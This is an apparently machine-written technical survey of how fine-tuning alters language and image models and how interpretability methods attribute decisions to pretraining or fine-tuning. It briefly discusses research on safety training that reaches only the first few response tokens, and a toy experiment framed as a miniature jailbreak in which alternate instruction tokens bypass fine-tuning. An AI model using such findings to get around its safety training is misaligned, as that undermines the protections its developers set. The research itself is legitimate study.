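# How deeply fine-tuning changes a model, and what that means for explaining its decisions

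## Fine-tuning, its several kinds of depth, and what an explanation claims

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network after a long, general round of training called pretraining. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Its developers then train it on a much smaller dataset to answer questions, sort legal documents or refuse dangerous requests. The base model is the network before the fine-tuning under discussion, and it may already have had some instruction training.

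Such a network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by matrices of weights and passes the result on. Training changes the weights, which in turn changes the numbers passed between layers, called activations. Some directions in the activations, called features, represent something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Pretraining builds a great many features, and a fine-tuned model may keep using them largely unchanged. Anyone explaining one of its decisions then has to distinguish the round of training that built a feature from the round that linked it to the outcome.

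### Ways of adapting a pretrained network

The fine-tuning method that uses the fewest resources trains only the last layer. In a language model, this layer is the matrix that turns the final activations into probabilities for the next token. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) calls this method head-only fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each customised copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, requires storing another 175 billion numbers.

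Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. The original matrix W₀ stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number that the developer chooses. LoRA therefore trains r(d + k) numbers, compared with dk for the full matrix. An attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 × 12,288, or 150,994,944 weights, while LoRA at rank 4 trains 98,304, or one for every 1,536. B starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. On the two GPT-3 tasks where Hu and colleagues varied the rank, rank 1 did about as well as rank 64, provided that they adapted more than one kind of attention matrix. They did not expect this to hold for every task, since one in a language foreign to the pretraining text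 might well need training of the whole model.

These options determine which weights can change; the training objective is a separate choice. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs each input with a desired output and raises the probability of that output token by token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with SFT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using about 13,000 training prompts and demonstrations from hired labellers.

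Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the supervised model. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers with a higher predicted reward. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the supervised model, proportional to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

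Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that pairs of answers are enough, one preferred (y₊) and one rejected (y₋), with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the reference model it started from, β sets how strongly the trained model is kept close to the reference, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

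### Four meanings of "shallow"

People who call fine-tuning shallow may have any of four things in mind, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Layer depth describes which layers developers trained, or which ones changed, counted from input to output. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, with fine-tuned versions of itself. When they fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could freeze all but roughly the last two layers with little loss in performance. In the version fine-tuned to parse grammatical structure, activations began to differ from the base model's as early as layer 4 or 5.

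Update size is how much the weights themselves change, and it can be measured in at least three ways. One is to divide the norm of the change by the norm of the original matrix, as *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) does for networks that process satellite images. A matrix's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Hu and colleagues examined a rank-4 update in the 48th layer of GPT-3. The update's norm was 6.91 and the original matrix's was 61.95, a ratio of 0.11. But along the few directions that the update occupied, the original matrix had a strength of only 0.32, so the update was more than 21 times as strong there. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the amplification of features that the model had learned in pretraining but that pretraining had not emphasised.

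Another measure is the share of weights that changed. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after training with seven reinforcement learning algorithms, a category in which they include DPO. Reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights, whereas SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The sparse changes were still spread across nearly every layer, and the update matrices had over 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank. They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces, and found that the KL penalty, which might be expected to limit weight changes, had little effect on it.

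The figure of "5 to 30 per cent" may not deserve its fame, because a share of changed weights means little without the threshold used to count them. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement-learning runs, sets the threshold at 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the base weights, and by that measure no weights changed. It describes the update as many tiny shifts spread across the model rather than a discrete subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues do have a second piece of evidence. When they repeated the training and let only the previously changed weights move, the model did as well or better on their tests, so those weights seem to be enough.

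Representational change is the difference between the activations of the two models on the same inputs. Its apparent size also depends on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that activations before and after SFT had a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. When the same activations were translated into features from a learned dictionary, their similarity fell as low as 0.557. The raw comparison may hide real changes, or the dictionary, which predates the fine-tuning, may exaggerate them, since a slight shift can switch a feature on or off.

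Finally, token depth is how far into a generated response the effect of training reaches. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave a safety-trained model and its base the same harmful request and the same opening of a harmful answer, then computed the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. In both the Llama and Gemma model families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Safety training doesn't always produce this pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that with a newer method, which trains safety through the model's reasoning, the divergence stays high throughout the response to harmful requests and low on general ones.

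The four kinds of depth can differ because they compare different objects: weights, activations and output probabilities. In LoRA, the change in a layer's output is B(Ax), which is zero for any input x with no component along the rows of A, however large B is, but can be considerable for an input that lies along them. The effect of a weight update on activations therefore depends on the input. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with its mathematical counterpart and found that the top 1 per cent of channels (single coordinates of a layer) by weight change and the top 1 per cent by activation change overlapped by only 3.8 to 5.6 per cent.

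Training only the last layer is the shallowest possible fine-tuning in terms of layer depth. It leaves the activations in earlier layers unchanged, but it can alter the probability of every token in every response. Conversely, developers sometimes train all the weights and mostly change the opening words of responses.

"Superficial" often also means that fine-tuning adds little information. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training only brings it out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made this measurable by looking for the shortest program that raises a given model to a given score. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems,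 while none of the untouched models in the study scored above 30 per cent. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, which left the weights unchanged. Training only the output layer, which earlier researchers had used to define "superficial", gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, so changing few layers is not the same as adding little information.

### What each kind of explanation claims

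Four kinds of explanation, which make claims of different strength, recur in research on fine-tuned models. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) applied all four to one case in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. Their base model was a small Qwen chat model that was already instruction-tuned. After they fine-tuned it with LoRA on bad medical advice, it recommended urgent care less often.

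Input attribution assigns shares of an output to parts of the input. The method used here, Integrated Gradients, adds up how sensitive the output is to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. Each score is a claim about how much of the output comes from that token, relative to the blank input. For one prompt to the fine-tuned model, "headache" had the highest score. When Ciaperoni and colleagues subtracted the base model's scores, "mild" had the largest increase.

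A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's frozen activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Even to show that the information is there, the probe's score has to be compared with a baseline. Merchant and colleagues' probe for parts of speech scored 97.5 out of 100 on pretrained BERT and about 84 on a BERT with random weights.

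A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In Ciaperoni and colleagues' SAE about 1.6 per cent of the features were active at a time. An explanation in these terms makes two claims at once, that the sum is a fair copy of the activation and that each feature's label is right. The labels come from people, who in this study read the ten prompts on which a feature was strongest. (A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, so that researchers can match their features.)

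An intervention changes an internal activation and checks whether the output changes. It is the only one of the four methods that directly tests whether the model uses that activation. Ciaperoni and colleagues copied the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at the third-to-last layer, and on 93 urgent prompts the fine-tuned model recommended urgent care 11.8 percentage points more often. This estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.2 to 20.4 points. Copying activations at the third layer did not significantly restore these recommendations. The result alone does not show what the activation represents. Much work on refusals intervenes on a single direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and on harmless requests.

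Explanations of fine-tuned models can misattribute a decision in three ways. One is to credit the wrong source. For example, a firm might fine-tune a model on customer emails, find a sarcasm feature in it and conclude that the emails taught it sarcasm, when the base model already had the same feature. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that studying the fine-tuned model alone cannot expose this error.

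An explanation can also fail more subtly, by using an outdated label. For example, researchers might name a feature "formal letter" because it was strongest on formal letters in the base model. After fine-tuning on fraud reports, the same feature might respond mainly to fake messages from banks and push the verdict towards "fraud". An explanation that still uses the old name would identify the right feature but misdescribe its role.

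An explanation can also name a feature that the model does not use. Merchant and colleagues could still use a probe to read grammatical structure from BERT after fine-tuning on sentence pairs, although earlier studies had shown that such models relied on shortcuts such as the number of words two sentences share. Someone who concluded from the probe's success that the model decides by grammar would be wrong about decisions based on those shortcuts.

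### A worked example: the ruler in the photograph

In a simple invented example, a pretrained image network turns a photograph of a skin lesion into two numbers, one for "ruler present" and one for "irregular border". The doctors who took the training photographs tended to lay a ruler beside the lesions that worried them. Fine-tuning leaves the network frozen and sets only the two output weights, 2 for the ruler and 1 for the border. These weights combine the two numbers into a score, and a higher score means a more suspicious lesion.

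One photograph has the features (1, 0.2) and scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2. Another has (0, 0.3) and scores 0.3. The scores differ by 1.9, to which the ruler contributes 2 × (1 − 0) = 2.0 and the border contributes 1 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.1. The ruler accounts for more than the whole difference, and the border slightly reduces it.

Pretraining supplied the ruler detector and fine-tuning supplied the weight on it, so which one caused the higher score depends on the model we compare with. If the fine-tuning data had held no link between rulers and disease, and the weights had come out as (0, 1), the scores would have been 0.2 and 0.3 and the order would have flipped. In that comparison, fine-tuning made the difference. Pretraining made the difference if we instead keep the weights (2, 1) and compare with a network that never learned a ruler detector, because its first number is always 0 and the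 scores are again 0.2 and 0.3.

Removing either the detector or the weight takes away the full 2.0, because the contribution is their product and a product is zero when either factor is zero. The two "effects" therefore add up to 4.0, twice what the ruler contributed. Averaging over the two orders in which the detector and weight might be added gives each 1.0, but this is a convention for dividing credit, not a finding about the network. The question "Which training caused this decision?" has no answer until someone states the comparison. Under any comparison, it is false that fine-tuning taught the network to detect rulers, because the detector stayed frozen throughout.

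## New tasks trained on top of a known pretrained ability

In the ruler example, the detector stayed frozen, so its origin was clear. Real fine-tuning usually changes every weight, and nobody has a full list of what the base model could do beforehand. Some researchers avoid this problem by building small networks with one known ability and retraining them. Others teach ordinary language models new facts that depend on facts the models already know. Both groups can then check whether the fine-tuned model still uses the ability or facts it started with.

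### The wrapper account

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning often leaves an ability intact and adds a small adjustment on top, which they called a wrapper. If the pretrained model computes f(x) from an input x, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper.

They define a model as having the capability f over a range of inputs if a linear readout from one of its layers gives f(x) for inputs x in that range. The model's final output doesn't have to be f(x), so a fine-tuned model can lose the old behaviour and keep the capability. They call g a wrapper when they can trace it to a few components, usually in the second half of the network. Removing those components, or training the model to forget them, should bring the old behaviour back.

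A pretrained ability f is strongly relevant to a new task if there is some function g for which g(f(x)) gives the right answer on every input the task covers, and weakly relevant if this holds only on the examples in the fine-tuning data. For example, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to continuing a film review in the same tone. Recognising negative words such as "not" is only weakly relevant, because these words usually signal a bad review but "definitely not bad" signals a good one.

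### A letter counter retrained on another letter

Jain and colleagues used Tracr, a library that compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. Their program counted the a's in a string. They then fine-tuned the network to count b's, using strings that always had q more b's than a's, where q was constant. The network could therefore get the right answer either by learning to count b's or by still counting a's and adding q.

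Suppose q = 2. Then f(x) is the number of a's and g(n) = n + 2. For a string with three a's and five b's, the shortcut gives 3 + 2 = 5, which is correct. It also gives 5 for a string with three a's and one b, where the right answer is 1. The fine-tuning data contain no strings of the second kind, so training never penalises the shortcut.

Jain and colleagues tested the network on strings with and without the constant difference to find out which solution it had learned. They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

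| Learning rate | Constant difference in the training strings | b's counted correctly where the difference holds | b's counted correctly where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | never | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | always | 100% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | never | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | always | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | never | 1.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.001 | always | 94.3% | 2.2% |

When the difference always held in training, the network was nearly perfect on strings with that difference and failed on almost all others, as would be expected if it added q to the number of a's. Its attention pattern is also consistent with this. Attention is the step in which a transformer, working at one position, draws on information from other positions. The compiled network attended only to a's, and after fine-tuning on these strings it still attended to a's and almost ignored b's.

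Jain and colleagues set a single weight to zero, which raised the fine-tuned network's accuracy at counting a's by over 60 per cent, but only when the training strings had the constant difference. The network still gave a range of answers afterwards, so the gain did not come from always giving one common number. An added constant is about the simplest possible wrapper, and a similar idea appears in one account of LoRA adapters.

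A compiled network is unusual because its original ability didn't come from training, so Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment on a transformer of about 3 million weights that had learned to count. They pretrained versions of it on strings from an artificial grammar, with five kinds of question about counting and locating letters, and varied how often the counting questions asked about b's. The pretrained model counted b's correctly 27.1 per cent of the time when 0.1 per cent of the counting questions asked about them, and 99.9 per cent of the time when 30 per cent did. In each fine-tuning string, the number of b's was exactly one more than the number of a's.

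The wrapper is clearest in the version that had rarely counted b's. After 10,000 steps at a low learning rate, it scored 99.9 per cent on strings with the extra b and zero on strings without it. On strings without the extra b, its accuracy at counting a's fell from 100 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Judged by behaviour alone, the model had lost the ability to count a's and gained only an unreliable imitation of counting b's.

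Three further tests examined the model's internals. The first was pruning. Jain and colleagues multiplied each neuron's weights by the gradient of the error at counting a's to estimate which neurons' removal would most reduce that error. Deleting 5 to 15 of these neurons made the model count a's again and lowered its accuracy at counting b's. Because they used the old task's answers to choose the neurons, the procedure is a kind of search for the old behaviour. Still, deleting so few neurons is unlikely to create a counting ability that wasn't already there.

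Next, they trained a linear probe on each of the model's six blocks. In most of the fine-tuned models, the probes could still recover the number of a's about as well as in the pretrained model. Probes alone can't show that a model uses the count, but together with the pruning result and the pattern of errors, they are good evidence that the answers depended on the counting ability learned in pretraining.

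The last test was to retrain the fine-tuned model on its original task, counting a's. It recovered the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps if the base model had been good at counting b's, and in about 3,000 if the base model had been poor at it. A model pretrained to count b's and then trained to count a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is not large, so relearning speed alone would be fairly weak evidence for wrappers.

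Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the old ability on purpose, by training the model to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. It relearned the correct answers about as quickly as the other fine-tuned models did. In a related experiment, they gave the model three instruction tokens that all meant "count" and fine-tuned it with only one of them. The model then failed to count a's when given that token, but if pretraining had included enough counting of b's, it still counted a's perfectly when given either of the other two. They present this as a miniature version of jailbreaks, the prompts that bypass a chat model's safety training.

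### When the old ability gives way

Fine-tuning can do more than add a wrapper, and the learning rate matters a great deal. When the Tracr strings had no constant difference and the learning rate was 0.01, the network learned to attend to b's and counted them well, though it still attended to a's. At 0.1, training damaged the compiled counter, and the network learned the new task by other means. Retraining at a low rate then did not restore the old ability. Jain and colleagues restrict their claims to learning rates one to three orders of magnitude below the average pretraining rate, which is common in fine-tuning but not universal.

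The share of exceptions in the training data also matters. At a learning rate of 0.01, when one training string in five lacked the constant difference, the Tracr network counted b's correctly on 97.0 per cent of strings without it. When only one in ten lacked it, accuracy was 39.3 per cent. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 2.3 per cent even when half the training strings were exceptions. So a low learning rate, often recommended for preserving what a model knows, also made the shortcut harder to remove.

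A strongly relevant pretrained ability offers only limited protection against learning a bad method. The grammar model that could already count b's started with 99.9 per cent accuracy. It was then fine-tuned at a medium learning rate on data where every string had the extra b. On strings without that pattern, it still scored 90.1 per cent after 1,000 steps, but only 19.6 per cent after 10,000. Fine-tuning had gradually moved the model from a good method to a bad one, because both methods fit the training data. When a fifth of the training strings were exceptions to the pattern, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

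A second Tracr program shows that a fine-tuned network can reach high accuracy by reusing its original computation or by learning a new one, and that accuracy alone doesn't reveal which happened. The program sorted the letters of a string in its first block and read off the fifth largest in its last. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find the letter at another rank, without any planted shortcut. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the network kept the sorting step, changed the reading step, and reached 91.1 per cent accuracy. Rates of 0.001 and 0.01 distorted the sorting step, and accuracy fell to 28.5 and 52.6 per cent. A rate of 0.1 also distorted the sorting, but accuracy was 99.3 per cent, so the network had presumably found another solution.

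All of these tasks are artificial, and in most of them the researchers planted the shortcut. As a check, Jain and colleagues pretrained 91-million-weight language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story came with instructions, such as a request for a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. In one version, they left out every story that had a twist. In a harsher version, they also added the twist instruction to stories without a twist, so that the models learned to ignore the instruction.

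Probes could still detect from the activations whether a story had a twist, with only a slight loss of accuracy, but recognising twists is not quite the same ability as writing them. The retraining test measured writing. It compared the model fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates with a model whose pretraining had contained no twists. Both initially wrote twists in 12 per cent of stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56 per cent of stories and the comparison model in 31 per cent. After 300 steps, the figures were 69 and 44 per cent. By 3,000 steps the comparison model had caught up on this measure, though its loss never got as low as the fine-tuned model's. These percentages come from an automatic classifier and fluctuate between checkpoints, but like the toy experiments, they indicate that the ability had survived.

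Pretraining can also leave a model relying on a misleading cue. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) marked training images with small coloured boxes that revealed the correct label. They count two models as using the same mechanism if the same changes to the input, such as a new background, leave both models' predictions unaffected. By that standard, ordinary fine-tuning on images without the cue could fail to stop a network from relying on it.

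### New facts built on old ones

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied this question in eleven openly available language models with between 2 and 27 billion weights. Some of these base models had already been through post-training. The models' knowledge came from ordinary pretraining, and the experimenters controlled only the training they added to it.

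They began with a relation that the models knew, such as the one from places to continents, and replaced each continent with a random animal. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", Paris is matched with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra". They fine-tuned each model on some of the places, using sentences about a fictional book in which every entry has an animal as its emblem. The sentences mentioned neither the continents nor the rule. Then they asked for the emblem of a place left out of the training data, such as Munich.

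Since the animals were random, the training sentences alone give no reason to connect Munich with crabs. The model can do better than chance only if it treats Munich like Paris in some way it learned earlier. In the wrapper account's notation, f maps a place to its continent and g maps the continent to an animal. Fine-tuning has to supply g, and the test shows whether the model composes g with f or only memorises a list.

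Mehri and Schütze trained all the weights for 20 passes through the data, with each fact in four wordings, so each model saw each fact 80 times. Every model memorised the list, with 100 per cent accuracy on the training places for every relation. Accuracy on the held-out places varied widely between relations, which Mehri and Schütze set out to explain.

They hypothesised that new facts generalise when a linear probe can easily read the old ones from the base model's activations. For each relation, they took the activation at the last token of a name, compressed it to 16 numbers and trained a probe to predict the original answer, such as the continent. They scored the probe on names it had not been trained on and subtracted the score of always guessing the most common answer. This procedure used only the base model and the names in the training set, so the prediction about generalisation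 did not use the held-out names.

Across 70 relations, such as companies and their headquarters or towns and their regions, the correlation between the probe's score before fine-tuning and the accuracy on held-out names afterwards was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. A straight line would therefore account for roughly 76 to 85 per cent of the variation in accuracy between relations.

Some relations may be easier than others, which could raise both numbers. Mehri and Schütze therefore controlled for how well the base model recalled the original facts, how many possible answers the relation had, how many names it was trained on, and how often those names occur in a large body of pretraining text. With all four controls, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. Randomly reassigning the animals or replacing them with words from thirteen other categories made almost no difference in the smallest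 model.

Recall correlated with generalisation at 0.63 to 0.74, but this fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for the probe's score. The probe's score still correlated at 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for recall. A model may be able to state a set of facts perfectly well and yet make little use of them when learning something new. Mehri and Schütze call such facts inert and the usable ones active. Anyone explaining a fine-tuned model therefore can't assume that it built on what it knows best.

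Mehri and Schütze also analyzed individual errors, not just whole relations. Each animal stands for one original answer, so a wrong animal can be translated back into a wrong answer. For example, if the zebra stands for Asia, a fine-tuned model that gives Munich the zebra has in effect placed Munich in Asia. There were 37,571 such errors, from 757 of the 770 combinations of model and relation (the other 13 had none). They compared each translated error with nine possible sources, including the probe's three highest-ranked answers for that name and the three answers the base model ranked highest when asked directly. When several sources matched the error, each received an equal share of the credit.

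The models' wrong answers matched one of the probe's three answers 21.5 per cent of the time. Some matches would occur by coincidence, so Mehri and Schütze also shuffled each model's wrong answers among its own errors. This preserves how often the model wrongly gives each animal but breaks the link to the name. After shuffling, the probe's share was 8.8 per cent. The base model's own top three answers matched 11.5 per cent of the errors before shuffling and 7.3 per cent after. The excess over coincidence was therefore 12.7 percentage points for the probe and 4.2 for the base model's direct recall.

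This suggests that the f inside g(f(x)) is closer to what the probe reads than to the base model's answers when prompted. But most errors did not match any of the probe's top three answers, perhaps unsurprisingly, since errors should be most common in relations that the probe reads badly. A larger gap is that Mehri and Schütze did not test an intervention, such as altering the continent information in a fine-tuned model's activations and checking whether the emblem changed with it. The correlations and the errors make reuse very likely, but Jain and colleagues showed it more directly by deleting neurons.

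Even so, the experiment shows that a model can still rely on its pretrained structure when training every layer could have replaced it. All the weights were free to change and the new facts were arbitrary, yet success on unseen names still depended on how the base model had arranged its knowledge.

### A circuit that fine-tuning improved

An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), found reuse in a full-sized language model using interventions. It tested Llama-7B, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, and three fine-tuned versions of it on keeping track of objects in boxes. Given a text that places an apple in box F and six other objects in six other boxes, the model has to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66 per cent of the time. Two of the fine-tuned versions, one using LoRA and one with all weights trained, were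 right 82 per cent of the time, even though they had been fine-tuned on arithmetic.

Prakash and colleagues first identified the base model's circuit, the set of components that performs the task. It consists of 72 attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) in four groups. Some heads locate the position of the right object, others pass the position along, and a last group uses it to fetch the object. When they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the model kept its full 66 per cent accuracy.

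Inside the arithmetic-tuned models, the same 72 heads scored 73 and 72 per cent, while random sets of equal size scored about 1 per cent. The original circuit had survived and improved, but it accounted for only 6 or 7 of the 16 percentage points that fine-tuning had added, and the rest required more heads. Circuits identified separately in the two arithmetic-tuned models had 175 heads each, including most of the original 72, and the added heads did the same kinds of work as the original ones.

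Prakash and colleagues identified which step had improved by copying activations from one model into the other. When they inserted the outputs of the object-fetching heads from an arithmetic-tuned model into Llama-7B, the base model performed as well as the fine-tuned one. However, their circuits consist only of attention heads. They left all the other layers running in every test, so two models could count as having "the same circuit" even if fine-tuning had changed those layers. They also limit their conclusion to one task and three fine-tuned models.

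Later work mostly supports reuse but reports differing amounts of new structure. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* compared fine-tuned models that share a base and found that the channels with the largest activation changes for a given language overlapped to varying degrees across models. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites further work in which supervised and preference training made models better at using the text in their context, largely through existing mechanisms. In contrast, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) describes fine-tuning as forming a new circuit, with many connections added and deleted in the middle layers and few in the early ones. Part of this disagreement may come from that study's method. It kept only connections with importance scores above the 95th percentile, so an existing connection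 that became stronger could count as new.

### What the fine-tuned model alone would not reveal

Suppose an analyst has the fine-tuned letter counter and its fine-tuning data, but not the base model. The analyst finds a number inside the network that rises by one with every extra b, and labels it "number of b's". The label fits every string in the data but is wrong. The analyst could discover the mistake without the base model by testing strings that break the constant difference between the number of a's and b's. But these tests would not show when the network learned to count a's, so the analyst could easily conclude that fine-tuning created the counter when it had only adjusted it. The tests also would not show that the network could return to its old task after losing a few neurons.

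An explanation of Munich's emblem based on the fine-tuning data might cite Paris, whose emblem is also a crab. That would be correct but incomplete, because it would leave out the one thing that connects the two cities, their continent, which the data never mention. An analyst who named features after the fine-tuning sentences might even call the feature for Europe "crab". If the model gave Munich a zebra, the answer would seem random to anyone who did not know that the zebra stood for Asia and that the base model's activations had already made Asia a likely mistake.

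An analyst who studied only an arithmetic-tuned model on the boxes task would find a circuit of 175 heads that tracks objects. They could describe the circuit accurately in every detail, yet might wrongly conclude that arithmetic training had taught the model to track objects. Only a comparison with Llama-7B shows that a smaller circuit already tracked them in the same way before fine-tuning.

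## Image classifiers retrained to different depths

Researchers can choose how deeply to fine-tune an image classifier by retraining some layers and freezing the rest. They can also add the evidence for the right answer to the picture, so they know in advance what a good explanation should point to. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) did both with brain scans in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*.

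### Brain scans with planted lesions

Oliveira and colleagues took flat slices from the scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five bright patches to each slice to imitate lesions found in ageing brains. The lesions in any one slice were either all round or all irregular, and the network had to tell which. They measured roundness as 4π times a lesion's area divided by its squared perimeter, which gives 1 for a circle. Round lesions had to score above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4.

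Oliveira and colleagues used VGG-16, an older network whose convolutional (image-filtering) layers form five blocks. They started with two versions. One was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and the other had been trained to tell women's brain scans from men's, using 24,924 slices without lesions. They then trained both versions on the lesion task at five depths. They describe the shallowest setting as retraining only the block nearest the input, the next as retraining the first two blocks, and so on up to the whole network. Developers who freeze layers usually retrain the ones nearest the output instead.

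To explain the classifications, they used eight attribution methods that produce heat maps with a score for every pixel. These included Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of one layer after another until it reaches the pixels. Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation also work backwards through the network, but discard negative signals.

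The lesions' positions are known, so each heat map can have a precision score:

precision = |Topₙ(s) ∩ F| / |F|

Here F is the set of lesion pixels, n is their number, and Topₙ(s) is the set of n pixels with the highest scores in the heat map s. If the lesions cover 400 pixels and 300 of the 400 highest-scoring pixels lie inside them, the precision is 0.75. A random heat map would have a precision of about 0.005, since each image has 72,900 pixels.

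Oliveira and colleagues trained 15 networks for each setting, kept the most accurate one, and compared explanations on the 2,371 test images that all the kept networks had classified correctly. Every setting except the shallowest reached over 90 per cent accuracy. The ImageNet version kept improving with depth, to nearly 100 per cent, while the brain-scan version did best with three blocks retrained.

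Explanations also generally became more precise as more blocks were retrained, although for some methods the gain levelled off or slightly reversed at four blocks. The source of pretraining mattered most when only one or two blocks were retrained. In those cases, all the attribution methods were less precise on the ImageNet version. Yet with two blocks retrained, that version classified images more accurately, so better classification did not guarantee better explanations.

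Across the settings as a whole, though, accuracy and precision rose together, with correlations above 0.9 for almost every combination of method and pretraining source. Depth might therefore improve explanations only by making the network better at its task. To check this, Oliveira and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks of similar accuracy. An early version of the study, *Benchmark data to study the influence of pre-training* (2023), lists their average accuracies:

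| Blocks retrained | ImageNet pretraining | Brain-scan pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| All layers | 89.3% | 89.4% |

At similar accuracy, explanations were consistently more precise after brain-scan pretraining. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because at 89 per cent accuracy an ImageNet network was well short of the best accuracy that version could reach, while a brain-scan network was closer to its best. The matched brain-scan networks also had learning rates about two to four times as high, so fine-tuning may have moved them further from where they started. In the letter-counting experiments, the learning rate alone could determine whether a network kept its old method.

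Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet networks still contained features for things like cats and dogs, which interfered with methods that trace activations back to the pixels. With Deconvolution, for example, the pixels marked as important formed a regular grid roughly in the shape of the brain. They also conclude that their findings challenge the common view that a network's first layers carry over well from one kind of image to another. That conclusion seems doubtful because, by their own description, every setting retrained the first block, and the shallow settings left only later layers frozen.

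### A low score can be the network's fault

A heat map can score badly because the method misrepresents what the network did, or because the network really used pixels outside the lesions. Oliveira and colleagues note that the brain tissue around a lesion could help a network subtract the background and distinguish the lesion more clearly. A heat map that highlighted this tissue would be faithful to the network's calculation but would score lower on the benchmark. The precision score measures whether an explanation highlights the evidence that separates the classes, which is not always the evidence the network used.

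A high score can also mislead. On a network with random weights, which guessed right half the time, most of the methods still gave the lesions more attribution than their surroundings, probably because lesions are brighter than most of the brain. A heat map centred on a lesion is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about lesions, unless it scores clearly higher than one from an untrained network.

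Even for accurate networks, individual explanations ranged from very good to very poor. The study also used only one architecture and an artificial task, since doctors do not diagnose patients by whether their lesions are round.

Other medical studies found effects in the same direction, though with less control over the right answer. *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* describes a network that detects an irregular heartbeat from electrical recordings. Pretraining one part of it to find P waves, the small bump before each beat, made the fine-tuned network's explanations concentrate on P waves. Earlier, in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the last layers of a skin-lesion classifier that they had trained to withstand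 small, deliberate distortions of its images. This made the heat maps less noisy, but the researchers judged the change by eye and called the work preliminary.

### How the last layer changes a heat map

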